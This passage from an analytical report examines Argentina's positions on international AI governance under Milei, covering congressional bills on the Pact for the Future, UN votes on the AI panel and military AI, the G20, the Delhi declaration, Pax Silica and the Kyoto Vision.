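One item on the board's agenda, a set of international guidelines on "people-centred" smart cities, was close to digital policy. Argentina thanked the experts who had written them and did not criticise the content, but it asked the board only to take note of the guidelines so that the programme's full assembly could decide. The dissociation had become a standard paragraph that Argentina could add to a statement while continuing to take part.

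### The reaction in Congress

Deputies in Buenos Aires began filing bills about the decision within weeks. Most were draft declarations or requests for information, so even if the Chamber had passed them, they would not have changed foreign policy.

Supporters wrote mainly about sovereignty. In bill 5522-D-2024, deputies asked the Chamber to welcome both speeches for reaffirming Argentina's sovereignty (Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 2024). Bill 5647-D-2024 describes the Pact as "globalist" but acknowledges that it is not binding, and presents the dissociation as a political message of autonomy with no direct effect on trade (Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 2024). That claim is more modest and more accurate than Milei's, since a non-binding text cannot take away Argentina's sovereignty.

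Opponents objected to how the decision was made and which countries it aligned Argentina with. In bill 5538-D-2024, deputies asked the executive which officials had assessed the decision and whether they had considered its effect on the trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American bloc to which Argentina belongs (Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 2024). The two blocs concluded their negotiations that December, so the decision evidently did not stop the deal. Bill 5539-D-2024 lists Argentina among a few countries against the Pact, with Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Nicaragua and North Korea (Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 2024), although Argentina had not voted with any of them.

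AI became part of the argument later. In a bill before Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2026), the deputy Roxana Monzón revived a proposal from the previous year urging the government to reverse its decision. She counted the planned scientific panel among the Pact's valuable features, at a time when new technologies could threaten democracy and human rights. In the bill, she came closer to debating the Compact's AI provisions than Milei or Mondino did in New York.

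### Did Argentina speak for the Global South?

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, has read Argentina's position more sympathetically, as an expression of wider unease in the Global South. Many developing countries were unhappy with the Pact. Algeria, Bolivia, Malaysia and Pakistan were among those that abstained on the Congolese motion. In the October debate, Pakistan's delegate, speaking for a group of like-minded states, regretted that the Pact did not mention sovereign equality or non-interference in internal affairs, an objection Milei could have shared.

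But most of these governments wanted the UN to do more. Pakistan's delegate also complained that the Pact weakened the understanding on climate finance, and called for a comprehensive answer to developing countries' debts. Cuba's delegate supported a stronger UN role in closing the digital divide. Milei, by contrast, wanted a smaller UN and saw its development programmes as part of what was wrong with it. The African Group, which speaks for more than 50 countries, moved to protect the Pact from Russia's amendment.

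The claim is even weaker on AI. In the February 2024 talks, the Group of 77 and China called for the UN to lead in AI governance and for all countries to take part on equal terms. Its members feared that a few rich states and companies would make the rules without them. Argentina belongs to the group but rejected the text that offered its members a panel and a forum.

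## What has Argentina done on AI at the UN, in the G20 and with the United States?

Under Milei, Argentina has accepted some international texts on AI and refused others. It let the General Assembly adopt several AI resolutions by consensus, told the UN in 2025 that it favoured shared norms for military AI, and signed two AI declarations led by the United States in 2026. But it did not vote for a UN draft on military AI in late 2025, and it did not join the 90 countries, including the United States, that endorsed a mild declaration on AI in Delhi.

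### Resolutions on AI in the General Assembly

Between March and July 2024, during Milei's first full year in office, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The United States led resolution 78/265 in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led resolution 78/311 in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, so Argentina did not have to vote for either. A government may let a resolution pass because it agrees with it, because it doesn't care much, or because it doesn't want to be the only one objecting.

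In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the resolution that set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI. An objection from Argentina would have been consistent with its earlier position, because it had already dissociated itself from the Global Digital Compact and the resolution presented the dialogue as a way to support the Sustainable Development Goals. However, the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes no Argentine speaker. Argentina may have recorded a reservation, but it did not force a vote. There was also no vote in December 2025, when the Assembly finished its review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that dates from 2003.

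The United States forced a vote on 12 February 2026 over the appointment of the panel's 40 members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2 (Paraguay and the United States), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

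Argentina therefore either voted for the appointments or did not vote. It could easily have been absent, because 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote that day. Either way, it did not support the United States on a question that mattered to Washington, while Paraguay did. Argentina was willing to be in a tiny minority. Six weeks later, it joined only Israel and the United States in voting against a UN resolution on the transatlantic slave trade (*Argentina votes against UN resolution on transatlantic slave trade*, Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

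### Military AI

Argentina explained its position on military AI in more detail. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on the subject, and the secretary-general collected governments' views. In its 2025 reply, Argentina accepted that the risks of military AI need attention on grounds of international law, ethics and "operational responsibility". It wanted armed forces to respect humanitarian law and human rights, and humans to stay in control of critical decisions.

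It described AI as a legitimate tool for defence, particularly in non-lethal roles such as logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefence and training. The dangers it listed were fairly conventional: AI could lower the threshold for using force and leave humans less time to decide, biases in the systems could go unnoticed, autonomous systems could spread to non-state groups, and the technological gap between states could become entrenched. Argentina called for common principles, verifiable safeguards and cooperative frameworks to deal with these risks.

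Argentina also said that governments should avoid "general or premature" regulation that would hold back legitimate defensive technologies, and that any new rules should distinguish clearly between lethal and non-lethal uses. But it called meaningful human control an unavoidable condition for both rules and operations. That condition is relevant to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Assembly covers these weapons in a separate series of resolutions. Argentina did not ask for a treaty to ban or restrict them in its reply.

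Argentina cited the 2024 conference of the Americas' defence ministers, which it hosted in Mendoza, as an example of regional work. A working commission there discussed responsible military AI, aiming to develop international standards jointly. Argentina ended its reply by recalling that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future. The preamble of resolution 79/239 mentions the pact, and Argentina said that the mention implied no commitment on its part.

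A diplomat reading this reply might have expected Argentina to vote for the next resolution. In late 2025 it did not. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each country's votes in the Assembly's committee on disarmament. To judge by its place in the list and its vote totals, the draft on military AI is L.46, and the committee voted separately on seven of its operative paragraphs, the ones that contain decisions and requests:

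| Paragraph | Argentina | United States | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstained | Against | 144–1–12 |
| 3 | Abstained | Against | 148–1–7 |
| 4 | Abstained | For | 149–0–7 |
| 7 | Abstained | Against | 144–3–9 |
| 8 | For | Against | 147–3–4 |
| 9 | Against | Against | 148–3–6 |
| 10 | Against | Against | 143–4–7 |

Argentina voted the same way as the United States in only two of the seven votes. On paragraph 4, which the United States supported, Argentina abstained along with Belarus, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Russia and Saudi Arabia. On paragraph 8, it joined the majority against the United States, Russia and Iran.

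The committee approved the whole draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Argentina did not vote for it. It had voted on each of the seven paragraphs, so it probably opposed the whole draft or abstained rather than missing the vote.

The Pact for the Future is probably not the only reason Argentina did not vote for the military AI draft. In the same committee, Argentina voted for four drafts on conventional weapons while dissociating itself, in its *Explicación de voto*, from any wording in them on the 2030 Agenda, the Pact or a gender perspective. It could have done the same with the military AI draft. Its dislike of "premature" regulation may be closer to the real reason, but that objection applies to particular rules and does not exclude others.

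### The G20

In November 2024, the heads of the G20 countries' parliaments met in Brazil's Congress and adopted a declaration that called for transparent, ethical and human-centred regulation of AI. Only Argentina did not sign it. *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Buenos Aires Times, 2024) reports that the declaration also covered reform of global governance, hunger, social inclusion, the environment and gender equality. Milei's government had already broken with the G20 in October over a ministerial declaration on women's empowerment, so AI may have had little to do with the refusal.

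The refusal also came from a parliamentary delegation, not the foreign ministry. It came only five months after the Chamber of Deputies hosted the regional summit on AI.

The G20 leaders' declarations of 2024 and 2025 both had passages on AI, but Argentina objected mainly to other parts. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, Milei let the declaration pass but objected to its passages on the 2030 Agenda, limits on speech on social media, and state intervention against hunger. In Johannesburg a year later, his government declined to endorse the declaration and complained chiefly about its treatment of geopolitical conflicts, including the one in the Middle East.

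The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. The September meeting of G20 innovation ministers produced what the White House called a "consensus statement". As a G20 member, Argentina presumably accepted the statement or at least did not block it.

### The Delhi declaration

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The final list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Paraguay and Peru are on the list, but Argentina is not. Uruguay, Ecuador, Venezuela, Panama, the Dominican Republic and others in the region are also missing, so Argentina's absence does not prove hostility.

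The declaration requires almost nothing of its endorsers. They say that AI should be affordable and widely available, and they "take note" of several voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. On safety, they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that leave room for innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

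Milei's usual objections don't apply to this declaration. It does not mention the 2030 Agenda, the Sustainable Development Goals or gender, and its endorsers twice promise to respect national sovereignty or national laws. The United States and Israel both endorsed it, so loyalty to his allies doesn't explain why Argentina did not. China and Russia also endorsed it, but that did not deter the United States. The Argentine government may have disliked the summit's emphasis on sharing AI resources, or it may not have made the effort to endorse the declaration.

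### Pax Silica and other agreements with allies

Argentina was much more active with the United States. In March 2026, its innovation secretariat and the US embassy opened a workshop in Buenos Aires on how to take part in setting international AI standards. According to the agenda, ANSI's *Argentina and AI Standardization* (2026), a Microsoft director gave the main introduction. Setting technical standards is also a form of joint rule-making, though companies have a large influence on it.

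In June, Argentina joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, energy, chips and computing infrastructure for AI. It is also meant to reduce dependence on China, which dominates rare earth processing. At a summit in Washington, Jacob Helberg, the US official who designed the project, announced that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week, bringing the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

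There were two texts at the summit, which press reports tend to confuse. Members of the coalition sign the Pax Silica Declaration, while a larger group of 35, including Argentina, signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Ambassador Alec Oxenford signed for Argentina on 25 June. Counts of the coalition's members vary. Argentine deputies put the total at 23 countries and entities, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the State Department published a full list of the joint statement's signatories and named ten new members of the coalition.

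In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Argentina and the other signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy secure and trusted AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and they want private investment in data centres and computing power. The wording is as soft as in the Santiago Declaration, with many phrases such as "we seek" and "we endeavor", but the statement does set out a common position on how governments should regulate AI.

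The embassy in Washington stressed innovation, fair competition and economic security, according to iProfesional's *Argentina trabajará con Estados Unidos para fortalecer la inteligencia artificial* (2026). In *Proyecto de Declaración* (2026), Giudici, Arabia and other supporters in Congress argued that membership could attract investors to the whole lithium chain, from extraction through battery-grade refining to making batteries for data centres. They also hoped for better access to loans and guarantees from the US development finance agency. They called the result technological sovereignty, a goal that Fernández's officials had linked to ethical regulation in 2023.

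That case depends on money that the joint statement doesn't promise. In his *Proyecto de Resolución*, a request for information in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, the deputy Maximiliano Ferraro asked what Argentina had agreed to supply and what it would get in return, including any share of a $250 million US contribution to an investment consortium for energy and minerals. He asked whether the texts were binding, needed approval from Congress, or limited Argentina's foreign or trade policy. He also asked whether the government had consulted the provinces, which under Argentina's constitution own the minerals. Ferraro's questions about dealings with Washington resemble those Milei's supporters raised about the UN's Pact for the Future.

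The trade agreement that Argentina and the United States signed on 5 February 2026 contains the firmest limit on future Argentine AI law. Under it, Argentina may not make companies disclose source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment (ARTI) signed*. Regulators and courts may still demand code or algorithms for a specific investigation. Once the agreement is in force, a law requiring every AI developer to hand over its code before launching a product would probably breach it.

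Argentina has also made an AI agreement with Israel, another of Milei's closest allies. The two countries' foreign ministers signed a memorandum on supercomputing, civilian uses of AI, training and joint research. DLA Piper's *The Isaac Accords* (2026) describes it along with several other agreements.

### The Kyoto Vision

On 4 October 2026, Argentina and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, another White House initiative. The signatories want to use advanced AI to speed up research and to give scientists better access to AI tools, data and computing power. El Cordillerano's *Argentina y Estados Unidos firmaron un acuerdo para impulsar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes proposals to combine long-term grants with rapid funding and prizes, to study which ways of funding science work best, and to support young researchers through scholarships and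 joint training. To act on these proposals, Argentina would have to spend public money on science, but the declaration sets no amounts.

Fabián Ruocco, an Argentine analyst, compared the Delhi and Kyoto declarations in ANDigital's *¿Delhi y/o Kioto?* (2026). He supported joining the Kyoto Vision and thought Argentina should use it to attract infrastructure and funding, but he criticized Argentina's absence from Delhi. He argued that a country that joins only the alliances that speed AI up, and misses the ones that discuss limits, may later have to follow rules that others have written. He noted that most of Argentina's new scientific partners had signed both texts. All 16 of those partners are on India's final list.

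Ruocco also reported the government's answer. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge of deregulation, said that Argentina's strategy was to avoid regulating AI in advance, because too much regulation "can discourage technological development". This is a reasonable argument against an early AI law at home, but a poor one for staying out of the Delhi declaration, whose endorsers did not agree to pass any law.

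Argentina lost little influence over rules by missing Delhi, however. Ruocco described it as a preventive agreement about shared governance, but its endorsers mostly welcomed voluntary projects. His warning applies better to the UN, where other Latin American countries have taken the leading roles. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the AI panel and dialogue, El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the dialogue, and Uruguay spoke for the developing countries' bloc when the General Assembly appointed the panel.

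### Partners or subjects?

Milei's choice of partners explains part of this record. CARI, a foreign policy institute in Buenos Aires, says his diplomacy is built on an alliance with the centre-right abroad, especially the United States, Israel and Giorgia Meloni's Italy, but is less strict in practice than in his speeches. The AI agreements he has pursued most actively involve these allies. But Argentina did not endorse the Delhi declaration or vote against the UN panel's members, as Washington would have preferred.

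The government favors agreements on investment, minerals, computing and science, and is wary of texts that mix AI with social policy or give international bodies a larger role. It has still asked for common principles and human control in military AI. On civilian AI, it has accepted common principles mainly when these involve less regulation, as in the shared position it signed on light regulation.
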